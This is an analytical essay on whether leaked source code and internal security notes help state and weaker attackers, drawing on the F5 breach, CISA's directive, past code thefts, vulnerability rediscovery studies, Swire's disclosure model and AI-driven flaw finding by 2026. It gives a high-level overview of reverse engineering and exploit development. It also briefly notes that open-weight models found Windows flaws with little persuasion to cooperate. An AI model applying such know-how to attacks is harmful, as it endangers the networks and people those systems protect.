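The customer files have drawn the least attention, but they are the closest thing in this case to a security architecture. F5's security chief described them in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) as mainly internal notes about dealings with customers, including troubleshooting information. Such notes can show how a particular company has set up its defenses. No review program would have given a government that information, and customers could do nothing about the theft until F5 told them.

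F5 found no evidence that the hackers had altered its code or the systems that build it, and two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, confirmed this. F5 also found no evidence that the hackers had accessed the code of NGINX, its other well-known product.

Neither F5 nor the US government has publicly named the country responsible. Insurance Journal's sources blamed Chinese state-backed hackers, an accusation a Chinese official called groundless. The sources also said the hackers used Brickstorm, a backdoor that Google's security researchers had described three weeks before F5's announcement. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) attributes the backdoor's use to a group called UNC5221 and to related groups with suspected links to China. The attribution to China is therefore plausible, but it rests on anonymous sources and the choice of malware.

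The same researchers had investigated break-ins at American law firms, software providers and technology companies. In several, the hackers used stolen passwords to log in to internal code stores and download whole repositories. The researchers thought the code might help the hackers develop zero-days. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Lurked Nearly 400 Days in Networks With Stealthy BrickStorm Malware* reports that Charles Carmakal, the chief technology officer of Google's Mandiant Consulting, believed the hackers were "analyzing the stolen source code to find flaws", which they could then use against other companies that run the same products.

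If Carmakal is right, these hackers thought they could still learn something from source code. They could buy a BIG-IP device and study it, and Chinese state hackers were attacking such devices well before the theft came to light. The Record's *CISA warns of ‘significant’ threat to federal networks* reports that contractors for China's Ministry of State Security had exploited a BIG-IP flaw from 2023. Whoever broke into F5 still thought it worth staying in its network for at least a year to get the code and the engineers' notes.

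The theft also shows how Schneier's guess about intelligence services can be right. The group that broke into F5 had some of the BIG-IP code by August 2025 and would have learned almost nothing from a public leak of the same files. Other countries' intelligence services would have learned a good deal, unless they also had copies. F5 said in October 2025 that it had not seen the stolen information shared publicly or on criminal markets, so weaker attackers apparently did not have it.

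### Why CISA saw a threat where Microsoft saw none

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, issued an emergency directive the day F5 announced the breach. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes CISA's warning that access to the source code could give the hackers "a technical advantage to exploit F5 devices and software". They could study the code and test it while it runs, find logical flaws and zero-days, and develop attacks for specific targets. A successful attack could let them steal the passwords and keys stored on a device, move through the network behind it and stay there. CISA called the hackers "an imminent threat to federal networks".

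Agencies had one week, until October 22, to install F5's updates. CISA also told them to take the devices' management pages off the public internet and to disconnect devices that F5 no longer supported. CISA officials said that federal networks had thousands of F5 devices but that no agency had confirmed a compromise.

| | Microsoft, 2020 | F5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of access to code | A few weeks | At least a year in the company's systems |
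| Code taken | Small parts of three products | Portions of BIG-IP |
| Notes on unfixed flaws | None reported | Yes |
| Who has to install a fix | Mostly Microsoft, for Azure and Intune | Every customer, on its own devices |
| Who judged the risk | The maker of the software | An agency defending its own government's networks |
| Judgment | Viewing the code adds no risk | Imminent threat |

Most of the urgency came from the unfixed flaws. With the engineers' notes, as with Microsoft's early warnings, an attacker didn't have to search for flaws, and at the time of the theft there was no update that would stop an attack. Security Boulevard's *Suspected Chinese Hackers Spent a Year-Plus Inside F5 Systems* (2025) quotes researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who called the potential impact "unique" because the hackers had taken confidential information on flaws that F5 was still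 fixing. CERT-EU's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in F5 Products* (2025), an advisory from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, says F5 released the patches on October 15. That was 67 days after the company discovered the intruders.

CISA's orders also fit this explanation. Installing an update closes the flaws that F5 knew about, but not those the hackers might later discover by reading the code. If the hackers had stolen only the code, CISA could still have warned that they had a technical advantage, but it would have had no new patches to demand within a week.

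A later case at Microsoft supports this reading. After the SVR's hackers returned in 2024, CISA issued an emergency directive about Microsoft too, telling agencies to look through the stolen emails and replace any exposed passwords and keys. The hackers also got into source repositories, but CISA did not order agencies to do anything about that. The agency seems to act quickly when hackers have taken something they can use at once, such as a password or a note on an unfixed flaw.

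The unfixed flaws explain only part of the difference. CISA said that the source code itself could help the hackers find new flaws, while Microsoft had denied that seeing code raised the risk. Some of this disagreement comes from their different incentives. Microsoft was reassuring customers about its own products. F5 had a similar interest, and its shares fell by more than 10 percent on October 16. CISA would have been blamed if hackers had breached a federal network after it advised calm.

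Another part of the difference is who can repair the product. Microsoft can quickly fix a flaw it finds in Azure because it runs the servers. F5 has to persuade its customers to update, and a week after the announcement it counted 24,000 downloads of the new releases. An attacker can probably use a flaw in the stolen BIG-IP code for longer than one in Azure, even if both are equally easy to find.

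Microsoft's position is therefore more reasonable for a few files from a service it runs itself than for the code of a firewall that thousands of other organizations run. CISA's position is more persuasive about the notes than about the code, since the hackers could, for instance, examine a running device without stealing anything.

### Attacks on F5 products in 2026

In October 2025, F5 said it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or would let an attacker run code remotely, and of no attacks using the flaws in the stolen notes. The first claim began to look doubtful in March 2026.

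It concerned CVE-2025-53521, a flaw in the part of BIG-IP that controls access to a company's applications. F5 had published and fixed the flaw on the day it disclosed the breach, when it believed attackers could use it only to make the system stop working. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026), F5 then received new information and raised the severity to 9.8 out of 10, because the flaw let attackers run their own code on the device without logging in, which hackers were already doing. SecurityWeek's *F5 BIG-IP DoS Flaw Upgraded to Critical RCE* reports that F5 confirmed the original patch worked, so customers who had updated promptly in October were protected from then on.

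Two security companies linked the attacks to the theft. Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* concluded that hackers "appear to have used the stolen data" to develop their attacks. Miller-Osborn (2026), in Dataminr's bulletin *Cyber Intel Brief*, called a link between the flaw and the breach "highly likely". Neither company published conclusive evidence of a link. The Stack reported the attacks alongside the breach but did not claim that one had led to the other.

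The link is plausible because F5 had said that its October updates fixed high-severity flaws described in the stolen information, and those updates included a fix for this flaw. If the stolen information covered it, the hackers may have understood what it allowed before F5 did. They would also have been the only attackers who knew about it until October 15. F5 has not said when the attacks began.

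Another explanation does not involve the theft. Once F5 had released the patch, anyone could compare the old version of the program with the new one, see what F5 had changed and work out how to attack systems that had not been updated. A skilled group had five months to do that before F5 raised the alarm.

The traces left behind are also inconclusive. The attackers switched off a security module in the operating system and tampered with the tool BIG-IP uses to check its own files, which suggests they knew the product well. But F5 said the attackers had failed to make the same changes on the second partition BIG-IP keeps for upgrades, so the tampering disappeared when a customer upgraded. Hackers with the code and the engineers' notes might have been expected to think of that, though they may not have had time.

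In September 2026 attackers were using another flaw in the same component before F5 had a patch for it. According to The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026), this flaw also lets attackers run code without logging in, but only on systems that issue access tokens to other applications. The releases F5 had offered as fixes in October 2025 were vulnerable too. Constantin's *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (2026) mentions more than 15,000 systems with the component exposed to the internet, although not all of them would have had the vulnerable setup.

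CISA had warned about this sort of attack, which used a new flaw that F5 did not know of when the hackers stole its code. But F5 and CISA did not say who was behind it, and nobody appears to have publicly tied it to the theft. State hackers were attacking BIG-IP before the breach, so one zero-day in the following year proves little about the theft's effect. The attacks of 2026 make CISA's concern look more reasonable than F5's early reassurance, but they do not show how much of the attackers' success, if any, came from the stolen code.

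### Google and Huawei

Source code theft was an established practice well before these cases. In January 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had stolen intellectual property from it the month before and had also targeted at least 20 other large companies. The security firm McAfee, which named the campaign Operation Aurora, later reported that the hackers had gone after the systems companies use to store and manage their source code, and that companies had protected these systems poorly.

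The New York Times reported in April 2010 that the hackers had taken code for Gaia, the system that checked passwords for most of Google's services. An anonymous source told the paper that the raid had lasted less than two days. Gaia was part of Google's own defenses and was not for sale, so no customer had a copy to study and no government had an agreement to review it. China apparently had to break in to get it. The raid was also far shorter than the hackers' time at F5, so a patient OC4 operation is not always necessary, especially when the victim has not thought of its code store as a target.

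American intelligence has done much the same. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, based on documents leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had entered the servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and copied internal emails. Der Spiegel added that the NSA had obtained the source code of some Huawei products. The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military. It also wanted to exploit the company's equipment, because many of the people and governments it spied on used it.

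Der Spiegel quoted an internal document in which NSA staff said they had so much data that they did not know what to do with it. If Huawei's code had leaked then, the NSA might still have benefited from findings published by outside researchers.

The Huawei operation and Aurora make the first premise more believable for equipment and services that matter to many countries, but not for ordinary companies.

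### Employees with access

Insiders can steal source code using the access their jobs give them. Xu Jiaqiang worked in China as a software developer for an American company that press reports identified as IBM, with access to the source code of a file system for large groups of computers. He resigned in May 2014 and kept a copy. Undercover FBI agents posing as buyers then contacted him. He sent them a working version of the software and told one of them that he could alter the code to hide where it came from. The FBI arrested him in December 2015, and he pleaded guilty in 2017 to economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In January 2018, a court sentenced him to five years in prison.

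According to US prosecutors, Xu meant the theft to benefit China's National Health and Family Planning Commission, a health ministry that could use good software. No one publicly suggested that the ministry wanted to look for security flaws. A state can therefore hold a company's code in an office unconnected to its hackers. Xu was also willing to sell the code to people he believed were private customers. If they had been criminals, a weaker attacker would also have had the code, and the second premise would have been false without any public leak.

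Employees can also put code within a state's reach without stealing it. In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. Because the engineers could not work on the systems directly, they passed instructions to American "digital escorts" with security clearances, who entered the commands. Some escorts told ProPublica that they lacked the technical skill to recognize harmful commands. Within days, Microsoft said that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud systems.

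ProPublica also reported in August that a team in China had for years helped maintain the version of SharePoint that customers run on their own servers, the same version hackers had attacked that summer. Microsoft said that an American engineer supervised the team, that managers reviewed its code, and that the company was moving the work elsewhere. ProPublica did not report that anyone on either team had spied or helped the hackers.

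The reports show that China had an opportunity to learn SharePoint's code, which is weaker evidence than a theft. The opportunity was a good one, because Chinese law can require citizens and companies to assist the intelligence services, and an engineer who repairs SharePoint needs to understand its code. Such an engineer is also more useful than a stolen copy, because they keep up with every change and can explain why the company made it. If a state has a source like this in the right team, a leak of the code adds very little. Outsiders can't tell whether a state has such a source, and the employer may not know either.

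### Thefts that nobody has found

All these cases are public because someone noticed the theft and then chose or was required to disclose it, or because Snowden leaked the documents. Copying code leaves the original in place, so a company whose code has been stolen sees nothing missing.

Yoder and colleagues found that the hackers using Brickstorm had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average. In many cases this was longer than the victims had kept their logs, so the investigators could not determine how the hackers had got in. In several others the hackers had already deleted their backdoor, and the investigators found it only in old backups. The average leaves out intrusions that no one discovered, such as those where the hackers left before anyone looked and no backup held traces of them.

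Not all detected thefts become public either. F5 reported its breach under a US stock market rule that took effect in December 2023, but the rule allows the Justice Department to delay an announcement. A privately owned company, or one that considers the loss immaterial, may have no duty to tell investors. Huawei did not announce the NSA's intrusion and may not have known about it.

The true number of thefts is therefore probably higher than the known number, perhaps much higher. That favors the first premise, but failed attempts rarely become public, so nobody can calculate how often states succeed when they try to steal a company's code. The known victims also tend to be companies whose products or services reach many other organizations, which makes their code worth stealing. There may be far fewer hidden thefts from companies whose designs would help an attacker against only one target.

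## What skilled attackers learn without the source code

An attacker can learn a lot about a program without its source code. Schneier relied on this in 2004 when he wrote that nobody needed the source to find holes in Microsoft's products. If he was right, a state may already know much of what a leak would reveal, even if it has never obtained the code. But this is far more plausible for some material than for the rest, depending mainly on whether the attacker can get a copy of the executable program.

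### Taking a shipped program apart

Customers usually receive a program as a binary, the machine instructions that a processor carries out. A compiler produces the binary from the source code. It normally discards the programmers' comments and many of the names they chose, but it has to keep the logic, because the program can't run without it. Reverse engineering means recovering that logic from the binary.

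An analyst may start with a disassembler, which lists a program's instructions in readable form, or a decompiler, which reconstructs source code that could have produced them. The reconstruction is hard to read, since a function that the programmers called "check password" may have only a number as its name. The analyst can also run the program in a debugger, which pauses it at any instruction and shows what is in memory. To find flaws, many analysts use fuzzers, which feed a program junk data until it crashes.

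After a program crashes, an analyst still has to find a reliable way to trigger the fault, work out whether an attacker could gain anything from it, and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) describe these steps in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The private research group they studied took a median of 22 days to get from a flaw to a working exploit. Finding the flaw generally took longer.

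An analyst can spend a year on one product, break it as often as necessary and rehearse an attack on their own machine until it works, all without the product's maker seeing any of it. Most of what they miss is information the engineers had but never shipped, such as the reasons for a design, the planned changes and the list of flaws still waiting for a fix. Working without the source code is also slow, which may be why the hackers in F5's network took source code for a product they could have bought.

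### Live services and internal systems

A company that runs a program on its own servers does not hand out a binary, so outsiders can only send requests and study the responses. They change one detail at a time and, over thousands of attempts, gradually infer the program's internal rules. An error message may reveal which software is running. A login page may respond more slowly when a username exists, because only then does it go on to check the password. If the service blocks a visitor after ten wrong guesses but not after nine, the visitor has learned one of its defensive rules.

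Probing has limits that reverse engineering does not. It shows how a service behaves but often not why, and it reveals nothing about parts that never affect an answer, such as a silent alert to a security team. Each request also reaches the defender, who can record it, slow it down or change the rules while the probing continues.

Internal systems are even harder to study, because companies don't distribute their network layouts, access rules or monitoring, and outsiders normally can't send requests to internal servers. An attacker can buy the same model of firewall a company uses and take it apart, but that won't show how the company has configured it or what systems it protects. To learn that, the attacker needs an insider, a leak or access to the network.

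Schneier's remark is therefore convincing for Windows, which anyone could buy, but much weaker for a security architecture. People who quote it after a leak of internal designs are misapplying it.

### How often others find the same flaw

Even with shipped software, two skilled teams studying the same program may not learn the same things. Researchers have measured this for flaws with the rediscovery rate, which is the share of flaws known to one party that another finds independently in a given time.

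Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the stock of a private group they call BUSBY, which finds flaws and develops exploits. They studied 207 of its exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, and searched public sources to see which of the underlying zero-days had become public. About 40 percent had, including eight that BUSBY disclosed itself, and 38 percent were still secret. The rest had an uncertain status or had disappeared when the maker rewrote the code. From a subset of 127, they estimated that an exploit and its flaws last 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A quarter last less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter last more than 9.5 years.

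They also asked what share of a stock of secret flaws other people would find and disclose in a year. The median was 5.76 percent, which their summary gives as about 5.7. If the rate stayed at 5.7 percent a year, others would find and disclose about 25 percent of the flaws within five years (1 − 0.943^5 ≈ 0.254).

The same report also supports a much higher rate of about 13.5 percent a year. Its survival curve has half of the exploits public after 5.07 years, and if the risk is constant, their average life of 6.9 years implies that higher rate. The lower rate includes flaws that vanished in a rewrite or had an uncertain status, none of which count as found by others, while the survival curve leaves them out. The lower rate is also a median, so a few years with many discoveries would barely change it. A fair estimate is that between a quarter and a half of a stock of such exploits becomes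 public in five years.

Some people in the trade would put it higher. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown of Exodus, which sells exploits, as putting their average shelf life closer to one year and the maximum at three. He was speaking from experience rather than published data, but exploit sellers do notice when their products stop working.

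*Taking Stock* (2017) used a different method and found higher rates. Herr, Schneier and Morris collected 2,679 records of mostly high-severity and critical flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, which was true of 340 records, or 12.7 percent. Both reports usually have to come before the maker releases a fix, because afterwards people have little reason to report the flaw.

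| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207 exploits from one private group | 2,679 flaws reported to four software projects |
| Period | 2002–2016 | 2009–2017 |
| What counts as rediscovery | Someone else makes the flaw public | A second party reports the flaw |
| Rate within 90 days | 0.9% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate within a year | 5.8% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |
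| Can outsiders check the data? | No | Yes |

The published rates correct an earlier version, which had counted some duplicates that Google's automated tests generated. Removing errors like these lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. The earlier version had also suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in attacks each year. Herr and colleagues dropped that estimate, so citations of it are out of date.

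The corrected rates are biased in both directions. They exclude discoveries that people keep quiet about and any made after a fix is out, which makes the rates too low. But some of the duplicates may not be independent, since researchers follow one another to promising parts of a program, and counting those would make the rates too high. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programs for reporting flaws, suggest that serious flaws are harder to find twice. Others also found 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1 percent of those in the next category down.

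The two studies also sampled different flaws. BUSBY's were ones a professional group had turned into working exploits, and such groups may look in different places and use different methods from public researchers. BUSBY is probably the better guide to a state's private stock, although it is only one group.

### What source code adds for flaw hunters

Ablon and Bogart's data allow a rough test of how much source code helps people find flaws. If it helped a lot, flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, should become public sooner than flaws in closed-source ones. The estimated life of a flaw was 6.5 years in open-source programs and 6.9 years in closed-source ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

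This supports Schneier, but not strongly. The ranges of uncertainty run from about four and a half to nine and a half years, so there could be a large effect that doesn't show up in the data. The programs also differ in other ways. Windows is closed, but it attracts many skilled people who make up for the missing source with effort. An obscure closed program wouldn't attract as many, so its source code might help an attacker much more.

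### Why the studies do not compare states

Neither study measures whether two intelligence services know the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart compared a private stock of flaws with public knowledge, and Herr and colleagues compared flaws reported by different people. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, critics of government secrecy worry most about adversaries who find a flaw and use it without telling anyone, and neither dataset would include those discoveries.

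The overlap between states could be higher than the published rates, because their services want access to similar targets and may search in similar ways. It could also be lower, because a service with a few good flaws in a product has little reason to look for more, so two services may each stop after finding different ones. Ablon and Bogart give both arguments and do not choose between them. One research team told them that others found its flaws less than once a year.

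Herr and colleagues mention one small piece of evidence from an actual state arsenal. Of five serious flaws in a leaked set of NSA tools, one had already appeared in attacks and been fixed. They warn against relying on this 20 percent figure because nobody knows how the five compare with the rest of the agency's stock.

These rates are still useful for judging the first premise, provided they aren't applied to design knowledge. Two competent teams that take apart the same program will largely agree on how it works, but they are much less likely to notice the same small mistake. So a capable state probably knows how a popular product works, but probably doesn't know most of the particular flaws that a leak of the maker's internal notes would expose.

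A state may not need those particular flaws. Ablon and Bogart conclude that a serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target by finding or buying one. Even so, leaked notes would save time. Experienced exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that a hint that a piece of code has a flaw can be enough for someone to find it, which is why many of them avoid discussing their work even hypothetically. A programmer's comment in leaked source code, such as a reminder to fix a check later, could be such a hint.

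### Two groups that had NSA tools before the leak

The Shadow Brokers leaks provide direct evidence that some state hackers held leaked material before it leaked. The Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group, published hacking tools online between August 2016 and April 2017. The tools belonged to a group that security companies call the Equation Group, which researchers widely believe is a unit of the NSA. Criminals and other states soon used the tools. One of them, EternalBlue, helped the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017.

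Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) showed that the Buckeye spying group had used some of these tools about a year before the final release. On March 31, 2016, the group attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor, and an hour later attacked a school or university in Belgium. Symantec did not name a country, but Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) connected the group with China.

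Buckeye's copy supported newer versions of Windows than the one that leaked. The group delivered it with its own tool, which used two zero-days, one of which the Equation Group's tools also exploited. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the American tools from captured network traffic, perhaps recorded during an Equation Group attack. Symantec considered theft from an Equation Group server or a disloyal insider less likely.

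The second case involves Jian, a tool that exploited a Windows flaw. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, when attackers were already using it, and attributed the attacks to APT31, a Chinese group. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) showed that APT31, which had appeared to find the flaw itself, had copied an American exploit called EpMe that dated from 2013 or earlier. APT31 made its copy in 2014, more than two years before the leak.

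Itkin and Cohen, who worked for the security company Check Point, got their evidence by reverse engineering. They noticed an unusual table of settings in Jian, searched for other programs that contained it, and found the leaked Equation Group files. They then rebuilt EpMe's source code from the binary and changed some of its fixed values, including a meaningless pair of Asian characters that it used as a document name. The exploit still worked, so its developers had chosen those values arbitrarily. Jian contained the same values, and two teams working separately were unlikely to have picked all of them.

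Jian also showed signs that the copiers did not fully understand the code. It included instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. Those instructions made sense only in the American original, where several exploits shared the same component. A message in the code referred to an "overflow", a different type of flaw. Itkin and Cohen thought that APT31 had captured the files during an American operation against a Chinese target or another network APT31 was watching, or by attacking the Equation Group's own infrastructure.

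These cases prove that the first premise is sometimes true, but they also show how incomplete a state's copy can be. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the program that manages the American tools, and Symantec inferred that the group had only a limited number of those tools. EpMe was one of four similar exploits in the leaked framework, and Itkin and Cohen found no sign that APT31 had EpMo, a closely related one. So the leak probably contained plenty that was new to both groups.

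Two cases cannot show how often this happens. Both involve the same American arsenal and groups linked to the same country, and researchers recognized the copies only because the leak let them compare them with the originals. Many more copies may have gone unnoticed because the originals never leaked. The rediscovery studies have the same problem, since a stolen flaw looks like an independent discovery until someone finds the original.

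The Buckeye and APT31 cases are also a poor guide to a leak of a company's defenses. Both groups may have obtained the American tools because the Americans used them, since a watchful target can capture a hacking tool used against it. Defending a network doesn't require sending its plans to attackers, so someone would have to take them.

### How AI had changed flaw hunting by late 2026

Both rediscovery studies describe a time when finding a flaw in a binary required a scarce expert and usually took weeks. By late 2026, AI models could do much of this work. *To the Frontier and Back Again* (McIntosh, 2026), an account of a talk given in Sydney that September, describes starting the most advanced models with an empty folder and a goal. The models found a confirmed zero-day in Windows, which is closed-source, in 76 minutes, though they still needed some human help.

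Other results suggest that this was not a fluke. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which includes challenges in analyzing binaries. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0 percent of the binary challenges on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four attempts. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9 percent and 68.7 percent. The test uses private programs, so the models presumably had not seen the source code in training.

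AI can rebuild source code as well as find mistakes in a binary. In *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, Zorz (2026) describes how the security company Intezer used AI to reconstruct code for the messaging program Slack and for Finder, the file manager on Apple's computers. Intezer worked from the shipped programs and the vendors' documents, and understood Slack well enough to add a feature to it. A reconstruction still lacks the original comments and the engineers' notes, but the gap between a shipped program and its source is much smaller than when Windows code leaked in 2004.

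Language models have also found logic bugs, which older tools usually miss. A fuzzer detects crashes, but a program with a logic bug keeps running normally while breaking one of its own rules, for instance by showing one customer another's files. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. The research also covered searching for new zero-days.

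It is unclear how AI has changed the rediscovery rate, because the data in both studies end by 2017. Two parties who point the same model at the same program will presumably find many of the same flaws. Herr and colleagues made a similar point about fuzzers, writing that malicious parties are more likely to get a tool that is widely available. But big programs may contain so many flaws that even similar searches overlap only a little. Ablon and Bogart wondered whether the low overlap in their data meant that flaws were plentiful or just very hard to find. The speed at which models now find new ones suggests that many had gone unfound only because nobody had the time to look. The overlap has probably risen, so the old figure of 5.7 percent is not a reliable estimate for 2026, but it may still be far below 100 percent.

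Faster discovery also makes a state's knowledge of flaws go out of date sooner. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) measured how hard flaws in Chromium and Firefox were to find, and concluded that finding and fixing them makes things harder for attackers. If makers use AI to fix flaws that would once have stayed secret for seven years, an intelligence service has to keep acquiring new ones, and would gain more from a leak of the maker's current list of unfixed flaws.

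### Whether AI narrows the gap

AI has almost certainly narrowed the gap between weaker and top-tier attackers for shipped software. A lone hacker with a few weeks and a small budget, whom RAND would place at OC2, can now attempt work that recently needed a specialist team. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes a free project that connects AI coding agents to professional reverse-engineering tools. More than 200,000 users of GitHub, the code-sharing site, have bookmarked it.

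AI companies can refuse to help with attacks, but this protects only against people who depend on their models. McIntosh repeated the search for Windows flaws with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. GLM found a flaw without help, and most of the others found one after a little guidance. Most also built a working proof of concept, which shows that the flaw can be used. McIntosh found that these models needed more help than the leading ones but much less persuading to cooperate.

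The gap has not closed, because finding a flaw is only part of an attack. A proof of concept that works on the researcher's machine may fail elsewhere, and two of BUSBY's exploits took two years or more to complete because of reliability problems. An attacker also has to reach the target, avoid detection and keep its access. States have people and infrastructure for this, and they can run the same models on far more computers. McIntosh was also a security researcher who knew what to look for, and a beginner using the same model might not recognize a false result.

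AI weakens the second premise of the argument about leaks, that weaker attackers do not already have the material a leak would reveal. If a criminal group can rebuild much of a shipped program's source code in a few days, a leak of that code helps the group less than it would have in 2016, and Schneier's doubt that the Windows leak helped anyone much now seems more plausible.

But AI also makes a leak easier to use. An AI agent can cheaply read the 55,000 files that Russ Cooper saw as an obstacle in 2004. If the leaked code belongs to a shipped product, an attacker could have used the same agent on the binary anyway. But attackers have no binary to analyze for a company's internal systems. An agent can probe whatever faces the internet, yet it can't analyze internal access rules or monitoring until someone leaks them.

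## What a public release adds for each kind of attacker

By the time a product's source code leaks, a foreign intelligence service may have read part of it, stolen another part and worked out much of the rest from the shipped program. The damage depends on how much that service still had to learn and on what everyone else learns. Between 2001 and 2004, Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security policy in the Clinton White House, developed a model for comparing what different attackers learn. The model isn't quantitative, but it includes most of the factors one would need to measure.

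### Swire's covered pit

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit in a path, covered with leaves and with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit may well stop the first trespasser. But someone who jumps clear will walk around it next time. Someone who falls in and survives can radio friends, who may post its location on the internet, and after that the pit will stop almost nobody.

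Swire concluded that secrecy protects less when attackers can try often, learn from each try and tell one another what they learned. All three are true of popular software, because an attack takes little effort, the attacker can see whether it worked, and the news spreads in a day. The US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its computers every month. Secret defenses will not stop such attackers for long, so popular software needs defenses that work even when the attacker knows about them.

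Some secrets survive repeated attacks. Trespassers can be filmed by a hidden camera without noticing it, so the hundredth knows no more about it than the first. Swire therefore thought that openness might suit firewalls and packaged software but not intrusion detection. Secrecy also helps protect a complex system such as a power grid, because an attacker cannot rehearse a full attack or easily learn beforehand how the control centers depend on one another. A defender can also make even a perfect map of hidden traps useless by removing the old traps and placing new ones at random.

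These exceptions cover much of the information in the plans of a company's own network, including its monitoring and internal access rules. Swire's model therefore predicts a larger loss from leaking those plans than from leaking product code, which attackers can already test as often as they like.

Swire's 2004 article, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, also considered defenders. Disclosure can alert more of them to a weakness and teach them how to fix it, so Swire sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

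| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

People who dismiss a leak are placing it in the top row. Swire thought disclosure helped defenders most when many outside users had to act and nobody could tell them without also telling attackers. He thought it helped them least in the military, where commanders know who the defenders are and can order them to make changes. A company's internal network is closer to the military case, because the staff who could repair it already have the plans.

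### When attackers already know

Swire thought it prudent to assume that a determined and resourceful enemy knows of any flaw the defender knows of, but many systems face no such enemy. Network security experts told him that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers were "script kiddies" who follow someone else's instructions. If a step fails, they may not understand why, while a skilled hacker might easily find a way around it.

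This comes close to the first two premises of the argument about leaks, that states already have the material and that weaker attackers do not. But Swire's advice, like Kerckhoffs's principle, was meant for people designing defenses. Swire also said that systematic research was missing on how such knowledge spreads.

In 2004 Swire compared the problem to the efficient capital markets hypothesis, whose strong form says that stock prices already reflect all information, public or private, so nobody can profit from a secret. He argued that open-source advocates similarly assume, implicitly, that outsiders already know everything relevant about software flaws, in which case publishing a flaw doesn't help attackers. Swire doubted that assumption because programmers had said that finding new flaws took expertise and hard work.

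### Aitel's and Shostack's objections

Swire posted the 2004 draft to Full Disclosure, a mailing list where security researchers published flaws. Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity replied the next morning in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004). Aitel called the draft "academic fluff" by someone who had never written an exploit, and rejected its comparisons with the physical world. "Do you know if I stole your chair today?" Aitel asked. People notice a missing chair but may not notice that someone has broken into their computer.

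Aitel's main example was Swire's passage about a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them booby-trapped to freeze the program permanently. Swire had written that a hacker with only one copy would find experimenting too risky. Aitel objected that one copy is enough, because a hacker can restore the program to any earlier state and run it as often as necessary. Swire conceded that the example could be better, but answered that Aitel had confirmed the paper's central point that computer attackers can try again and again.

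Aitel thought this confused two meanings of "attack". Researchers attack a program by analyzing it on their own machines, which is different from breaking into somebody's network. Swire noted that an attacker may lack continuous access to software running on someone else's system. Aitel accepted that web applications were an exception, but said there were very few others.

Aitel was right about shipped software, but the exception matters far more now than it did in 2004, because companies run so much more software on their own servers.

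Aitel was less convincing on how hard flaws are to find. He argued that the work could not be very difficult because most people who did it earned between what a gas-station attendant and a first-year lawyer make. Pay may indicate what it costs to find a flaw, but not whether two people will find the same one, and the measured rediscovery rates suggest that they often don't.

Another participant, Barry Fitzgerald, argued that free-software advocates demand openness only for programs that people receive, not for the programs or network a company keeps to itself. Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, called this critique "really thoughtful". It is also a good reply to anyone who cites the success of open-source software to play down a leak of internal security plans.

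Adam Shostack, a security expert, liked the paper but doubted that anyone could estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, gives the example of a defender who assumes "that'll take them weeks to figure out". Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard to make. Ed Felten made the related point on Freedom to Tinker that one can calculate the odds of guessing a random key but not the odds of guessing a design.

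Shostack also objected to the comparison with stock markets. He argued that attackers need only enough information to get in, not all the relevant information, and that it is hard to know how well their underground market supplies it. Swire replied that, if so, attackers as a group are closer to an efficient market than the paper had assumed, which leaves less reason to keep flaws secret.

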